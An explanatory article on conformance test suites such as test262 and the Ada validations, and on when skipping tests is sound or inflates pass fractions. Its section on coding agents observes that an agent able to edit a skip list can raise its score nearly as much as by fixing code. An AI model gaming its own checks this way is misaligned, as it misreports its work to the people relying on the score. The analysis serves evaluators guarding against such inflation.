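# When Skipping a Conformance Test Is Legitimate and When It Inflates the Score

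## Conformance suites, skip lists and pass fractions

A conformance suite is a set of tests meant to check a program against a written specification. The program under test, called the implementation, may be a compiler, a graphics driver or a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs the scripts in web pages. Independent teams often implement the same specification, and a shared suite helps each of them find where its program departs from the text. People usually summarize a run by its pass fraction, which is the number of passes divided by the number of tests counted (the denominator).

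Teams rarely count every test. They keep a skip list, a file naming tests that the runner (the program that executes the suite) leaves out. They record other tests in advance as expected failures, which still run but aren't flagged when they fail. Sometimes they edit a test or the runner itself. An exclusion is any step that keeps a failure from counting against the score. Some exclusions are sound, for instance because the test itself is wrong, while others only raise the pass fraction, and a skip list entry looks the same in both cases.

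Test262, the official suite for JavaScript, is a convenient example because its rules and several engines' exclusion files are public. TC39, the committee that writes the JavaScript standard (formally ECMAScript), also maintains the suite. TC39 is "upstream" for teams that run the suite on their own engines.

### From a clause to a test

A new test262 file must include the identifier of the clause it tests, and it usually quotes the relevant steps. TC39's *Test262 Authoring Guidelines* include a worked example for String.fromCodePoint, a function that turns numbers into characters. Unicode, the international catalogue of characters, stops at number 1,114,111. The quoted specification step therefore requires the function to throw a RangeError, the language's error for out-of-range values, if a number is below zero or above that maximum. The example checks the upper limit with two assertions,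 that the function returns the right character for 1,114,111 and that it throws a RangeError for 1,114,112. An engine whose limit is one too low fails the first assertion, and an engine with no upper limit fails the second.

The clause governs every number, but this test checks only two. Neither is negative, so an engine that accepted −1 would pass this file. Another file may catch the mistake, but a suite can test only a sample of the cases its specification covers. A perfect score is therefore evidence of conformance, not proof of it. A single failure does show a departure from the specification, provided that the test is right.

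According to the README of TC39's *Test262*, the suite had over 50,000 test files as of May 2025, covering most of the standard's algorithms and grammar rules. TC39 does not consider the coverage complete and acknowledges that the suite may contain "omissions and errors".

TC39 also requires tests to exercise observable behaviour, and it rejects tests that would rule out extensions the standard permits. Each test must rest on citable normative text, meaning text that sets a requirement rather than explaining one, so anyone who disputes a test can in principle check the clause. This is harder for old tests, some of which cite a section number from an unspecified earlier edition.

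### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Clauses differ in how strongly they bind. Many specifications mark the difference with words that Bradner (1997) defined for internet standards in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD lets an implementer do otherwise for valid reasons in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the full implications. MAY marks an optional item, which one vendor can include and another omit.

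A specification can impose requirements around a feature even when it makes the feature optional with MAY. An implementation that omits the feature MUST still be prepared to work with one that includes it, perhaps with reduced functionality.

A 2017 amendment by Barry Leiba, published together with Bradner's text, adds that the words have their special meanings only in capitals and that normative text need not use them at all. For example, the String.fromCodePoint step that the test quotes states its requirement as an instruction to throw an exception, without the word MUST. Searching a specification for capitalised keywords will miss requirements like this one.

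### The results a test can have

Under the basic rule in TC39's *Interpreting Test262 Tests*, a test passes if it runs to the end without an uncaught exception and fails otherwise. A negative test instead contains a faulty program, and the engine passes only if it produces the specified error in the specified phase, such as parsing or execution.

Most files run twice, once normally and once in strict mode, a less forgiving variant of the language, so the number of "tests" depends on whether one counts files or runs. In *js262-faceoff*, a contest in which AI models wrote JavaScript engines, Seconds_0 (2026) counted 91,280 cases in just two of the suite's directory trees.

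Pass and fail are not enough to describe a whole run. The other terms in common use are these:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | The implementation met the test's conditions. |
| Fail | The implementation did not meet them. |
| Skipped | The runner never ran the test. |
| Expected failure | The test failed, and someone had recorded in advance that it would. |
| Unexpected pass | The test passed, although the record lists it as failing. |
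| Inapplicable | The test is correct, but its subject does not arise for this implementation. |
| Withdrawn | Upstream found the test incorrect and removed it for every implementation. |
| Timeout | The test did not finish within the runner's time limit. |
| Runner error | The fault lies in the runner or its set-up, so the result is no evidence about the implementation. |

Whether a test is inapplicable or withdrawn is a judgement about the test, which a runner cannot detect by running it. Logs usually show an inapplicable test as a plain skip. Sometimes the suite provides a mechanical rule for making the judgement. Test262 has one flag for tests that apply only where the running script may pause and wait, and another for tests that apply only where it may not. A script is always in one of these two situations, so any test flagged for the other is inapplicable.

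TC39 lets implementers choose how long to wait for an asynchronous test to finish, and counts the test as failed if it times out. Whether a test times out therefore depends partly on the limit chosen by whoever runs the suite.

Runner errors can greatly inflate or deflate a pass rate. In the contest that Seconds_0 ran, a program that did nothing and exited normally at first passed roughly 79% of the cases, because it never threw an exception. After Seconds_0 required a signal that each test had reached its end, the same program scored zero. Chrome's developers had the opposite problem with Temporal, JavaScript's new date-and-time library. A public dashboard showed a low pass rate, which Chromium's *Intent to Ship* for the feature attributed to a bug in the dashboard's infrastructure. The developers' own runs gave a pass rate of 99%.

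Labels also differ between runners. One of Mozilla's runners in the Firefox code base reports a failure only when a test throws the suite's own error type, and labels any other uncaught exception "ERROR". Under TC39's rules, both are failures. Calling a function that the engine lacks normally throws one of those other exceptions, so a tally that ignored errors would miss real failures.

### What exclusion files look like

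The developers of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, keep a status file for test262. Each line pairs a test, or a pattern matching many tests, with the results that will raise no alarm. These three lines come from an old version, written while V8 was still adding features from the 2015 edition of the language:

```
'built-ins/Proxy/*': [FAIL],
'language/default-parameters/*': [SKIP],
'language/types/number/S8.5_A2.1': [PASS, FAIL_OK],
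```

The first line records every test in a directory as an expected failure. The second keeps a directory from running, and the third accepts either a pass or a failure. The file sorts its entries under headings for bugs, missing features, deliberate incompatibilities, invalid tests, and skipped tests, most of which take too long. A V8 patch from mid-2015 also has headings for "harness issues" (failures that V8's own runner caused) and for tests that the 2015 edition had made obsolete.

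Many entries link to a bug report, but some have no settled reason. One group of internationalization tests is labelled "needs investigation". According to the comment there, V8's developers will later file the failures as bugs, or reclassify them as deliberate incompatibilities if the tests prove broken or ambiguous. In such cases, the developers exclude tests before settling on a reason, and they may never settle on one.

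Marking a test as an expected failure preserves more information than skipping it, because the test still runs and will pass unexpectedly once someone fixes the underlying bug. Maintainers then know they can remove the expected-failure entry. V8's developers nonetheless preferred SKIP for some tests of a regular-expression feature that V8 had not implemented. Those tests check that the engine throws an exception, and an engine without the feature may throw one for an unrelated reason and pass by accident.

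Wildcard patterns shorten the file but make it harder to see which tests it covers. The mid-2015 patch replaced two wildcard lines with 37 single entries for one number-formatting function. Entries can also depend on the platform. For six internationalization tests, the old file accepts either result on Linux but skips them on macOS, citing the same bug for both.

Some entries last a long time. Bug 4248 was in the old V8 file, and a much later one, from version 9.2.132, still lists expected failures under it. The later file also uses a more specific mark, FAIL_PHASE_ONLY, for negative tests where the engine produces the right error in the wrong phase.

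WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, splits the work between two files. According to WebKit's *Test262 Tools*, the configuration file can skip tests by directory path, by language feature or by single file. A shortened version of the example there reads:

```
skip:
  paths:
    - test/built-ins/Atomics
  features:
    - SharedArrayBuffer
  files:
    - test/built-ins/Array/prototype/unshift/length-near-integer-limit.js
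```

Skipping by feature works because test262's files list the features they need. TC39 asks for a dedicated flag on tests for new proposals so that users can omit them more easily. This makes a skip list harder to interpret, since one feature name can remove tests in many directories.

WebKit's second file lists the expected failures. Each entry gives the test's path, the mode (default or strict) and the exact error message, so a developer can notice when a test begins to fail in a new way. WebKit says the file is meant to let developers see only the errors they introduce. One command rewrites the whole file from the current results, which is useful after the suite is updated, but it also records failures caused by recently introduced faults. Updates to the file are routine. Suzuki (2026) opened a ticket for one, *Unreviewed, update test262 expectation file with Tahoe*, in March 2026, and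 the change was in the main code base within nine minutes.

Firefox's list, like V8's, groups tests by reason. It has one heading for tests disabled because Firefox intentionally behaves differently, and another for features available only under certain conditions.

### The pass fraction, and agents that can edit it

Whether skipped tests count in the denominator can affect the pass fraction more than anything in the implementation. Moddable, a company that makes a JavaScript engine called XS for small devices, publishes the fraction both with and without them. The January 2026 revision of its *XS Conformance* (2026) lists 41,527 tests of the language's built-in functions, of which XS passes 36,937, skips 4,538 and fails 52. The pass fraction is 88.94% with the skipped tests in the denominator and 99.85% without them. Tests of Temporal account for 4,380 of the skips.

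These questions are more pressing now that developers use conformance suites to guide coding agents, AI systems that write and run code independently. A suite gives an agent thousands of small tests and quick feedback on each. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) describes how Andreas Kling used agents to port part of the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a new browser, to Rust. Kling chose to port that part first partly because test262 covers it so well. The port took about two weeks, and Willison quotes Kling calling a suite of this quality "a huge unlock". Willison had already described conformance suites as "the cheat code" for building a browser with AI.

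*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler that passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini's main lesson was that the check on the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem. A skip list is part of that check, so an agent that can edit the list controls some of the evidence about its own work.

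Some evaluators choose the tests themselves, so the agent can't change the denominator. Seconds_0 scored every engine on the same 91,280 cases with an outside judge, and the best one, by Claude Fable 5, passed 97.7%. The C compiler task in *SpecBench* (2026) has 46 visible tests and 299 hidden ones. By contrast, the engine in *writing a js engine using claude code* (2026) passes 97.4% of 45,087 tests, a subset of test262 that its developer chose to target. The 97.7% and 97.4% scores cannot be used to rank the two engines because their denominators differ.

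Suppose an agent's implementation passes P out of N tests. Fixing one failing test raises the pass fraction from P/N to (P + 1)/N, a gain of 1/N. Skipping that test instead raises it to P/(N − 1), a gain of P/(N(N − 1)), which for a large suite is almost exactly P/N times the gain from a fix. A skip is therefore worth about half a fix at a pass fraction of 50%, and about 99% of one at 99%. A skip takes only one line in a text file, while the last failures in a mature engine are often the hardest to fix. Skipping the 52 cases that XS still fails would raise its published 99.85% to 100% with no change to the engine.

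## What separates a legitimate exclusion from an inflated score

An exclusion is legitimate if it meets three conditions:

1. Relevance. The test has no bearing on the conformance claim, or an implementation that fully conforms to the specification could fail it.
2. Equal treatment. Whoever excludes the test applies the same reason to tests that pass as to tests that fail.
3. Disclosure. Whoever publishes the score reports the exclusion with it.

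A conformance score is meant to support a conformance claim. A complete claim names the specification, its version, the optional parts it covers and the platform. The score is inflated when exclusions that the claim does not justify raise the pass fraction.

The same skip list can therefore be sound for one claim and inflate the score for another. If an engine lacks an optional date library, its developers can skip the library's tests when they claim conformance to the core language, but not when they also claim to support the library.

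### Relevance

Readers can judge whether an excluded test is relevant only if the claim is precise. *WFDB-x* (2026), for example, translates an existing C package for physiological signals, such as heart recordings, into seven programming languages. It reports that all seven versions pass the 1,098 normal cases of its conformance suite, and 877 more for a legacy mode, on a reference platform. It specifies the processor type, the operating system and the version of each language's compiler or interpreter.

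Some of the project's tests need /dev/full, a special file that behaves like a full disk, and the runner skips them on systems without it. These skips don't affect the claim, which is about a Linux machine where the tests do run. If the developers claimed conformance on every operating system, the same skips would leave part of the claim untested.

The claim also determines what a conforming implementation may do. The WFDB-x suite compares output byte for byte, including error messages. For a translation that should behave exactly like the original, a differently worded error is a failure. Many specifications require an error but don't specify its wording, so an implementation could conform to one of them and still fail the same test.

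Coding agents often write tests that are too strict. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four agents turn specifications in ordinary language into validation harnesses, which are programs that check an implementation. No agent produced faithful harnesses for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The harnesses raised false alarms when their checks asserted more than the specification requires.

"Could fail" is too loose by itself, because any implementation could fail any test if the machine ran out of memory at the wrong moment. The condition only works if the person excluding the test can describe a conforming implementation that fails it, including what it does differently and which part of the specification allows that.

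Developers may also be able to satisfy the condition by narrowing their claim. Suppose an engine fails many tests of sorting and number formatting, and its developers claim conformance to "the language except sorting and number formatting". The failing tests are no longer relevant to the claim. I don't think the definition should forbid narrowing a claim this way.

The narrower claim may well be true, and it doesn't mislead a reader who sees it in full. But it covers only part of the language, so the developers can't call it conformance to a specification that requires both features. They inflate the score when they calculate it for the narrower claim but report it as conformance to the whole specification.

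Exclusion is harder to judge when a faulty test still reveals a bug. Suppose a test requires a particular error message where the specification requires only some error, and an engine reports no error at all. Excluding the test meets the relevance condition, since a conforming engine that worded its message differently would also fail. But the engine that reports no error still violates the specification, and a repaired test would catch this, so repairing the test is better than excluding it.

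### Equal treatment

Suppose a suite has 1,000 tests, of which 200 concern an optional feature. An engine passes 150 of those 200 and 700 of the other 800. Its developers could calculate three scores:

| Tests excluded | Passes | Denominator | Pass fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 1,000 | 85% |
| All 200 tests of the feature | 700 | 800 | 87.5% |
| Only the feature's 50 failures | 850 | 950 | 89.5% |

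The 85% fits a claim that includes the feature, the 87.5% fits a claim that leaves it out, and the 89.5% fits no sensible claim. The 89.5% combines the 800 other tests, of which the engine passes 87.5%, with 150 feature tests that remain only because the engine passed them. Their guaranteed 100% pass rate raises the score from 87.5% to 89.5%.

Excluding a whole group of tests can also lower a score. It raises the score only if the engine does worse on that group than on the rest, as it does here (75% against 87.5%). If the engine had passed 190 of the 200 feature tests, the full score would have been 89%, and dropping the feature would have reduced it to 87.5%. Dropping only failures never lowers the score, because the number of passes stays the same while the total number of tests shrinks. An engine that passes at least one test would score 100% if every failure were removed.

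Medical statisticians face the same problem when they leave patients out of a clinical trial. Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, covers patients who turn out not to have met an entry criterion after the researchers have randomly assigned them to a treatment. Researchers can exclude such patients without risking bias only if four things are true:

- They measured the criterion before the random assignment.
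- They can detect violations completely objectively.
- They scrutinize all patients equally.
- They exclude every violation they detect.

These rules carry over quite well. Test exclusions should be based on something that doesn't depend on the result, such as the list of required features in a test262 file. A skip list entry for a feature then removes all of that feature's tests, whether or not the engine would have passed them.

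A larger suite doesn't protect against selective exclusion. *Hypothesis-Testing Demands Trustworthy Data* shows something similar for experiments, using simulations that removed the 10% of each sample that least supported the hypothesis. With the standard significance test, the false positive rate was then 36% in samples of 87 and 95% in samples of 487. False positives were more likely in the larger samples because the bias remained while the random noise shrank.

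Developers investigate failures and rarely look at passes, so they find faulty tests mostly among the failures. This is a problem for the condition, but often a small one. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 tests are wrong and the engine passes ten of them. Removing only the ten that fail gives 850 out of 990, or 85.9%. Removing all 20 gives 840 out of 980, or 85.7%. Reviewing every pass would take far more work than that difference justifies. But once developers find a fault, they can usually search the suite for other tests that have it.

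*GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of 110 programming tasks in a networked game engine, revised its tests and instructions after its developers inspected failures in preliminary runs by eleven agent configurations. They then froze the tests, had every configuration solve all the tasks again and graded only the new submissions. This meant no one could adjust a test after seeing the submissions that counted, although a faulty test that every configuration passed could have survived because failures guided the revisions.

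Requiring equal treatment doesn't constrain developers when a reason for exclusion, such as a missing file, covers only one test. They could exploit this by wording each reason narrowly, so a reason should apply to every test its justification covers. For example, if developers exclude tests because a platform has no time-zone data, they should exclude every test that needs the data, not just the ones that fail.

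If the developers drop the whole feature, they can still report its 150 genuine passes out of 200 as a separate score, so that information isn't lost.

### Disclosure

Even a relevant and even-handed exclusion can mislead readers if it isn't disclosed. The engine passed 700 of the 800 tests the developers counted. If they publish 87.5% without mentioning the missing feature, a reader who knows that the suite has 1,000 tests will assume that the engine passed 875 of them.

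Psychologists have proposed a strict version of this condition for experiments. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that undisclosed flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly increases false positives. One of its rules, as quoted by a commenter on the blog post *researcher degrees of freedom* (2012), is that authors who eliminate observations must also report the results with those observations included. For a conformance suite, this means publishing the pass fraction with and without the excluded tests, as Moddable does for its XS engine.

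Sometimes one sentence is enough to show that an exclusion hardly affects the score. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which AI models fix real bugs in open-source projects, and the research group Epoch AI runs a version of it without some of the samples. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* states that 484 samples remain and estimates that the exclusion would lower one model's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

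A total count of skips is much less useful than separate counts for each reason. Goldis's *What does "skipped" mean* gives the example of a report with 340 passes and 27 skips. Someone may have skipped those tests deliberately, or a broken set-up step may have stopped them from running. Goldis also notes that two popular JavaScript test runners, Playwright and Cypress, use "skipped" for opposite cases. Counts by reason avoid this ambiguity. The SWE-bench run summary, for instance, has separate counts for tasks that the model failed to solve, tasks with an empty answer and tasks where an error prevented any result.

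Disclosure does not make a bad exclusion legitimate. If the developers publish the 89.5% together with a list of the 50 failures they dropped, they have hidden nothing, but the number still matches no claim. Disclosure does let readers correct the score, provided they also learn how many of the feature's tests passed.

Large exclusions deserve some suspicion even when the developers disclose them. The FDA guidance recommends analysing a trial both with and without the patients who broke the protocol, and says that agreement between the results increases confidence in them. But it also says that having to exclude a substantial proportion of patients casts some doubt on the whole trial. Similarly, if half the tests in a conformance suite are out of scope, the rest may still support a narrow claim, but a reader should ask whether anyone needs such a limited implementation.

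Many skip lists don't affect any published score. WebKit's developers, for example, record expected failures so that they notice only new errors. They aren't claiming conformance, so there is no score to inflate. The conditions matter once someone quotes a pass fraction from such a run.

### Whether intent matters

None of the three conditions depends on the developer's intent, so calling a score inflated does not accuse anyone of deception. If a developer misreads a clause and excludes 30 tests that the engine should pass, the pass fraction rises as much as it would if the developer had meant to deceive, and it is equally poor evidence of conformance.

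Statisticians reached the same view about data analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that choices that depend on the data can mislead even when researchers run only one analysis and don't search for a favorable result. *Garden of forking paths*, a glossary entry by the research-training project FORRT, likewise notes that unintentional practices can have the same effect as deliberate ones. A developer who studies each failure in good faith and finds a plausible excuse for some of them can inflate the score in much the same way.

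A selfish motive doesn't make an exclusion unsound. Someone who wants a higher score may search hard for faulty tests and find real ones. Reviewers can therefore decide whether the score is right without knowing the intent, which helps when the exclusions come from a coding agent whose intentions are hard to establish. Intent does matter for deciding whether to trust the same person's other exclusions, and whether to respond with a correction or a sanction.

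### The Ada compiler validations of 1985

The US Department of Defense sponsored the programming language Ada and ran a programme to validate its compilers. A testing team ran a standard suite at each vendor's site. The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1985) reports results for a Verdix compiler on version 1.6 of the suite, which had 2,162 tests. The compiler passed 1,865 and failed none. Another 231 tests did not apply to it, and the suite's maintainers had withdrawn the remaining 66.

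The pass rate depends on which tests are counted. It is 86.3% across all 2,162 tests, 89.0% across the 2,096 that remain after removing the withdrawn ones, and 100% after also removing the inapplicable ones.

Reports of the same title and year cover other compilers. The Ada Validation Facility tested one by Alsys, which ran on a VAX and produced programs for an IBM PC. It also tested a TeleSoft compiler on two machines made by Gould, a PowerNode 9050 and a CONCEPT/32. None of them failed a test:

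| Compiler | Passed | Inapplicable | Withdrawn | Share of all tests | Share without withdrawn tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdix | 1,865 | 231 | 66 | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| Alsys | 1,815 | 281 | 66 | 84.0% | 86.6% |
| TeleSoft, PowerNode | 1,811 | 285 | 66 | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| TeleSoft, CONCEPT/32 | 1,797 | 299 | 66 | 83.1% | 85.7% |

The lack of failures is less impressive than it looks because vendors submitted their own test results for review before the visit, and the review had already shown that each compiler passed every applicable test.

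The number of withdrawn tests is the same in every row because withdrawal depends only on the test. The facility's definition covers tests that have an invalid objective, fail to meet their objective or use the language illegally. For example, three of the 66 withdrawn tests set a variable solely to trigger an exception, which some compilers never trigger because the standard allows them to optimize the assignment away. A conforming compiler could therefore fail these tests, so they were withdrawn for every compiler, including those that passed them.

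Whether a test is inapplicable depends on both the test and the implementation. The facility called a test inapplicable if the test used features that a compiler need not support, or may support in a way the test was not written for. The two TeleSoft rows show how much the platform can matter. Both are for version 2.3C3 of the compiler, but 14 more tests were inapplicable on the CONCEPT/32. Thirteen of them needed several of a program's internal files to share one external file, which that implementation did not support. The other wrote a line longer than the machine's output system allowed.

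Most of the inapplicable tests concerned the precision of floating-point numbers, the format that computers use for most fractions. Verdix's compiler supported at most nine decimal digits, which ruled out 221 tests, and TeleSoft's supported at most six, which ruled out 254. These exclusions satisfy equal treatment because each compiler declares its maximum in a named constant, so anyone can work out which tests exceed it without running them.

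The less capable compiler therefore had more inapplicable tests and the same perfect score. The 100% is the right figure for claiming that a compiler conforms to the Ada standard, since the standard permits both maximums. But it doesn't show whether the compiler supports nine digits, so a buyer who needs them has to read the list of inapplicable tests, which the reports print with reasons.

The facility required vendors to implement the entire standard, so a test could be inapplicable only where the standard left a choice. It also expected a compiler either to pass each test or to show that the test did not apply. Each report's results applied only to the computers, operating systems and compiler versions it named.

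The 17 capacity tests fit the definition less well. They check limits such as how deeply a program can nest loops, for which the Ada standard sets no minimum. The facility counted a test as inapplicable if it was too large for the compiler. Alsys's compiler passed 14 and could not handle the other three. This rule violates equal treatment because it removes the tests a compiler can't handle and keeps the ones it passes.

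The rule made no difference to Alsys's score, because the compiler had no failures elsewhere. It would slightly raise the pass fraction of a compiler that did. One solution is to drop all 17 tests from the score and report the capacities separately. Another is for vendors to declare their limits in advance, so that the score counts every test within those limits and no others.

A withdrawn test is not always wrong. The stated reason for withdrawing four tests was a question about the language that "could not be resolved quickly", and nobody had yet established whether a conforming compiler could fail them. Withdrawing them was still reasonable, because their results meant little until the question was settled and the withdrawal applied to every compiler.

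Withdrawing tests can also discard good checks along with bad ones. Upstream withdrew a series of 25 arithmetic tests because two of the cases in them, C and I, allowed too narrow a range of answers, and this removed the other cases as well.

### Three ways to count a skipped test

A skipped test has no result, so whoever calculates the score has to decide what to do with it. They can leave it out, count it as failed or count it as passed. Let P be the number of passes, F the number of failures and S the number of skips. The table applies each rule to the earlier example, first with all 200 feature tests skipped and then with only the 50 failures skipped:

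| Rule for skips | Formula | All 200 skipped | Only the 50 failures skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | P/(P + F) | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| Count as failed | P/(P + F + S) | 70% | 85% |
| Count as passed | (P + S)/(P + F + S) | 90% | 90% |

The rules create different incentives. When skips count as failures, skipping a failing test doesn't change the score, and skipping a passing one lowers it. When skips count as passes, skipping a failing test raises the score as much as fixing it. When skips are left out of the calculation, skipping a failing test usually raises the score by less than fixing it would.

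Counting skips as failures is the safest rule when nobody has checked the reasons. *GameEngineBench* applies the same rule to other kinds of missing evidence. It counts crashes, missing results and timeouts as failures, but reruns attempts lost to infrastructure faults under a fixed policy. Fixing the denominator in advance also stops missing results from shrinking it. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) does this for one of its measures, using the whole planned set of tasks as the denominator.

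However, the rule penalizes implementations for choices that the specification allows. Verdix's compiler would score 86.3% and could never reach 100%, although the validators found no departure from the standard. Developers might add unneeded features just to make more tests applicable.

Leaving skips out avoids this and is the right rule for exclusions that meet all three conditions, but it is also the easiest rule to abuse unnoticed. *FeatureBench* (2026), a benchmark of larger programming tasks, defines its pass rate as passed tests divided by executed tests. Its stricter measure requires the test runner pytest to exit with its success code. Pytest also returns that code when tests are skipped, as long as nothing fails, so neither measure alone would reveal that a test had stopped running.

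If a run skips every test, the fraction passed is 0/0, and a programmer has to choose what score to assign. SWE-bench's *Harness API* includes a function that returns 1, a perfect score, when no tests remain to count. According to a comment in the code, this is why the grader treats a skip as a failure for tests that a fix should make pass. Otherwise, a change that made all of those tests skip would count as a complete solution.

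Counting skips as passes is never right for a conformance claim, because a test that didn't run is no evidence that the implementation meets the requirement. It can make sense when checking only for regressions. For tests that passed before a change, SWE-bench's grader counts a skip as a success, on the grounds that a skipped test is not a regression.

People may mistake a report that no tests failed for a score. The code of Google's operating system Fuchsia includes a sample of the output that the build tool CMake should print when a run skips its only test. The summary line reads "100% tests passed, 0 tests failed out of 1", and the skipped test appears further down in a list of tests that did not run. Someone who copies only the summary line would report a perfect score for an implementation that the run did not test.

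## Optional features and features not yet built

Skip lists often treat three different things alike:

- An optional feature is part of the specification, but an implementation may leave it out.
- A proposal is not yet part of the specification.
- An unbuilt feature is one that the specification requires and the developers have not implemented.

Developers can skip tests of optional features and proposals without narrowing their conformance claim, because an implementation can lack both and still conform. If they haven't yet built a feature the specification requires, they have to count its tests as failures or narrow the claim, because an implementation that lacks a required feature does not conform, whatever the reason.

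The skip file of QuickJS-ng, a small JavaScript engine, shows how easily these get mixed up. The copy in version 0.12.0 of rquickjs, a package for using the engine from the Rust language, has a single list of language features that includes these two lines:

```
ShadowRealm=skip
tail-call-optimization=skip
```

ShadowRealm, a way of running code in isolation, is a proposal. Tail-call optimization lets a function end by calling another without using more memory, and the standard has required it since 2015. The file doesn't show which feature is proposed and which is required.

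### Declaring options before testing

Engineers who test communication protocols have a standard procedure for this, ISO/IEC 9646. Before testing starts, the supplier completes an implementation conformance statement, which declares what the product supports. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1995), the part of the standard about these statements, describes the blank form as a questionnaire or checklist. The form is meant to cover every requirement and every optional or conditional function in a specification.

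Each row gives an item's status, such as mandatory, optional or conditional (required only in stated circumstances), and the supplier states whether the product supports the item. According to Iteris' *Notes on Protocol Implementation Conformance Statements (PICS)*, a "yes" means that the implementation meets all the relevant requirements cited in that row.

ITU-T's *Recommendation X.290* (1995), the matching text from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, sets out what happens next:

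1. The testers compare the answers with the specification's rules about which capabilities a product must have.
2. They use the answers to select tests. They keep the tests of every mandatory capability and of each option the supplier claims, and leave out the rest.
3. They run the selected tests. Their report lists the whole suite and identifies the tests they ran.

A supplier who answers "no" for an optional item avoids its tests, but a "no" for a mandatory item reveals a nonconformity in the first step, before any test has run. A supplier therefore can't use the form to hide an unbuilt feature the way they could use a skip list.

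Two products may conform to the same protocol and still fail to work together because they support different options. Profiles, which are published selections of options, reduce this risk. A profile can restrict the answers a supplier may give, for example by making an optional item mandatory. A supplier who claims conformance to the profile then can't skip that item's tests, although one who claims conformance only to the underlying protocol still can.

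### Ada's specialized annexes

The Ada validation programme worked in a similar way after the language's 1995 revision. The new standard had a core and six optional annexes for specialized needs, such as real-time systems and numerical computing. Validators ran an annex's tests only when the vendor claimed to support it, and they ran them in addition to all the core tests.

The Ada Validation Facility's December 1995 report on AdaMagic, a compiler by Intermetrics, lists annex results and core results in separate tables, so a good result on an annex could not make up for failures in the core. Of the 31 tests for the real-time annex, AdaMagic passed 19, one did not apply, and upstream had withdrawn the other 11.

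Both tables have one column for tests that were "not applicable" and another for tests that were "not supported". The "not supported" column existed because the suite covered a transition period, when a vendor could earn a certificate without passing every test of the features new in 1995. The facility graded tests of missing features as "not supported", so buyers could see what a certified compiler lacked. AdaMagic had no tests with that grade. Intermetrics had to sign a declaration that it knew of no deliberate deviations from the standard, other than omissions documented in the report.

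### Feature tags and new editions

Test262's feature tags allow a similar selection without a questionnaire. TC39 accepts tests for a proposal once it reaches stage 3 of the committee's process. At stage 4, the proposal is finished and will enter a coming edition of the standard. An older copy of the tag list, kept by V8's developers, puts proposed and standard features under separate headings. It recommends one tag per proposal rather than one per added function, so skipping a tag normally skips all of the proposal's tests.

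A proposal keeps its tag when it enters the standard, so a sound skip can become unsound without anyone editing the skip list. This is about to happen with Temporal, the date-and-time library. It advanced to stage 4 in March 2026, according to Igalia's *Temporal Reaches Stage 4* (2026). Philip Chimento of Igalia, which co-led the proposal, said that Temporal would be part of the 2027 edition. The 2026 edition became official on June 30, according to W3Schools' *ECMAScript 2026*. Developers can skip Temporal if they claim conformance to the 2026 edition, but not if they claim conformance to the 2027 edition.

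The choice of edition makes a large difference to the score of Moddable's XS engine. Its January 2026 results skip the 4,380 Temporal tests, 78 tests of built-in functions that need joint iteration (looping over several sequences together) and six that need Atomics.pause (a hint to the processor that a script is waiting). *TC39 promotions and one withdrawal* (2026) reports that joint iteration and Atomics.pause had also reached stage 4 by May. If the January results still hold, XS scores 99.85% on built-in functions for the 2026 edition and 89.1% for the 2027 edition, which counts those 4,464 skips as failures.

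Developers can make such corrections easier by sorting their skip lists by reason. A 2024 version of *test262_config.toml*, the skip file for the Boa engine, has separate headings for "Unimplemented features" and "Pending proposals". To score Boa against the standard, a reader can start by adding the tests under the first heading back to the denominator.

### How XS and QuickJS-ng disclose their skips

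XS and QuickJS-ng are both small engines with similar gaps, but their developers disclose them very differently:

| | XS | QuickJS-ng |
|---|---|---|
| Pass fraction in the documentation | With and without skips | None, only a link to a public dashboard |
| Number of skipped tests per feature | Yes | No |
| Known failures | Listed, often with a reason | "Approximately 94", in a separate file |
| Tail calls | Built, with one recorded failure | Skipped |
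| Test of assignment to an undefined global variable | Counted as a failure | Excluded |

In the last two rows, XS looks worse because its developers disclose more openly. XS implements tail calls but misses one case, so its record includes a failure, while QuickJS-ng's developers skip the whole feature and record no failures.

Moddable reports that XS passes 43,291 of 43,780 tests of the language's syntax and core behaviour and skips 470. The pass rate is 98.88% when the total includes the skipped tests and 99.95% for "implemented features". Moddable describes the skipped features as proposals that XS does not yet implement. This is wrong for one of them, which lets a module export values under arbitrary names and has been in the standard since 2022. Counting its 16 tests as failures would lower the 99.95% by less than 0.04 percentage points.

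XS's figures also treat proposals slightly unequally. Moddable skips tests for proposals that XS lacks but keeps tests for those it has built. In January the proposals it kept included explicit resource management, which closes files and releases other resources automatically. XS passed all 330 tests of that proposal's main built-in objects. Removing those tests would change the score by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, because XS passes nearly everything else too. An engine that failed more of the other tests would gain more from keeping them.

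Elsewhere Moddable is stricter than it needs to be. More than half of XS's 52 failures on built-in functions occur because each XS virtual machine has only one realm, or set of global objects. Test262 tags the tests that need a second realm, and the core language gives scripts no standard way to create one, so Moddable could have made a case for skipping those tests. Skipping them would have raised the score from 99.85% to about 99.95%.

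QuickJS-ng's documentation is harder to rely on. Its *Test262 Compliance* lists "some RegExp modifiers" under "Skipped Proposals", although modifiers for regular expressions (text-search patterns) joined the standard in 2025. The list also includes explicit resource management, which the skip file in rquickjs 0.12.0 no longer skips, so at least one of the two is out of date. The list leaves out tail calls. QuickJS-ng's *Testing* nevertheless describes the tests that run as "all applicable".

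How the developers handle the v flag, a newer mode for regular expressions, is a more serious problem. The documentation and the skip file both list the flag as supported. But the skip file also excludes 140 of its tests by name, under a comment that support is in progress, and leaves its other tests in the run. The developers should either count the failures or stop listing the flag as supported. XS passes every test in the two directories that contain the 140 excluded tests.

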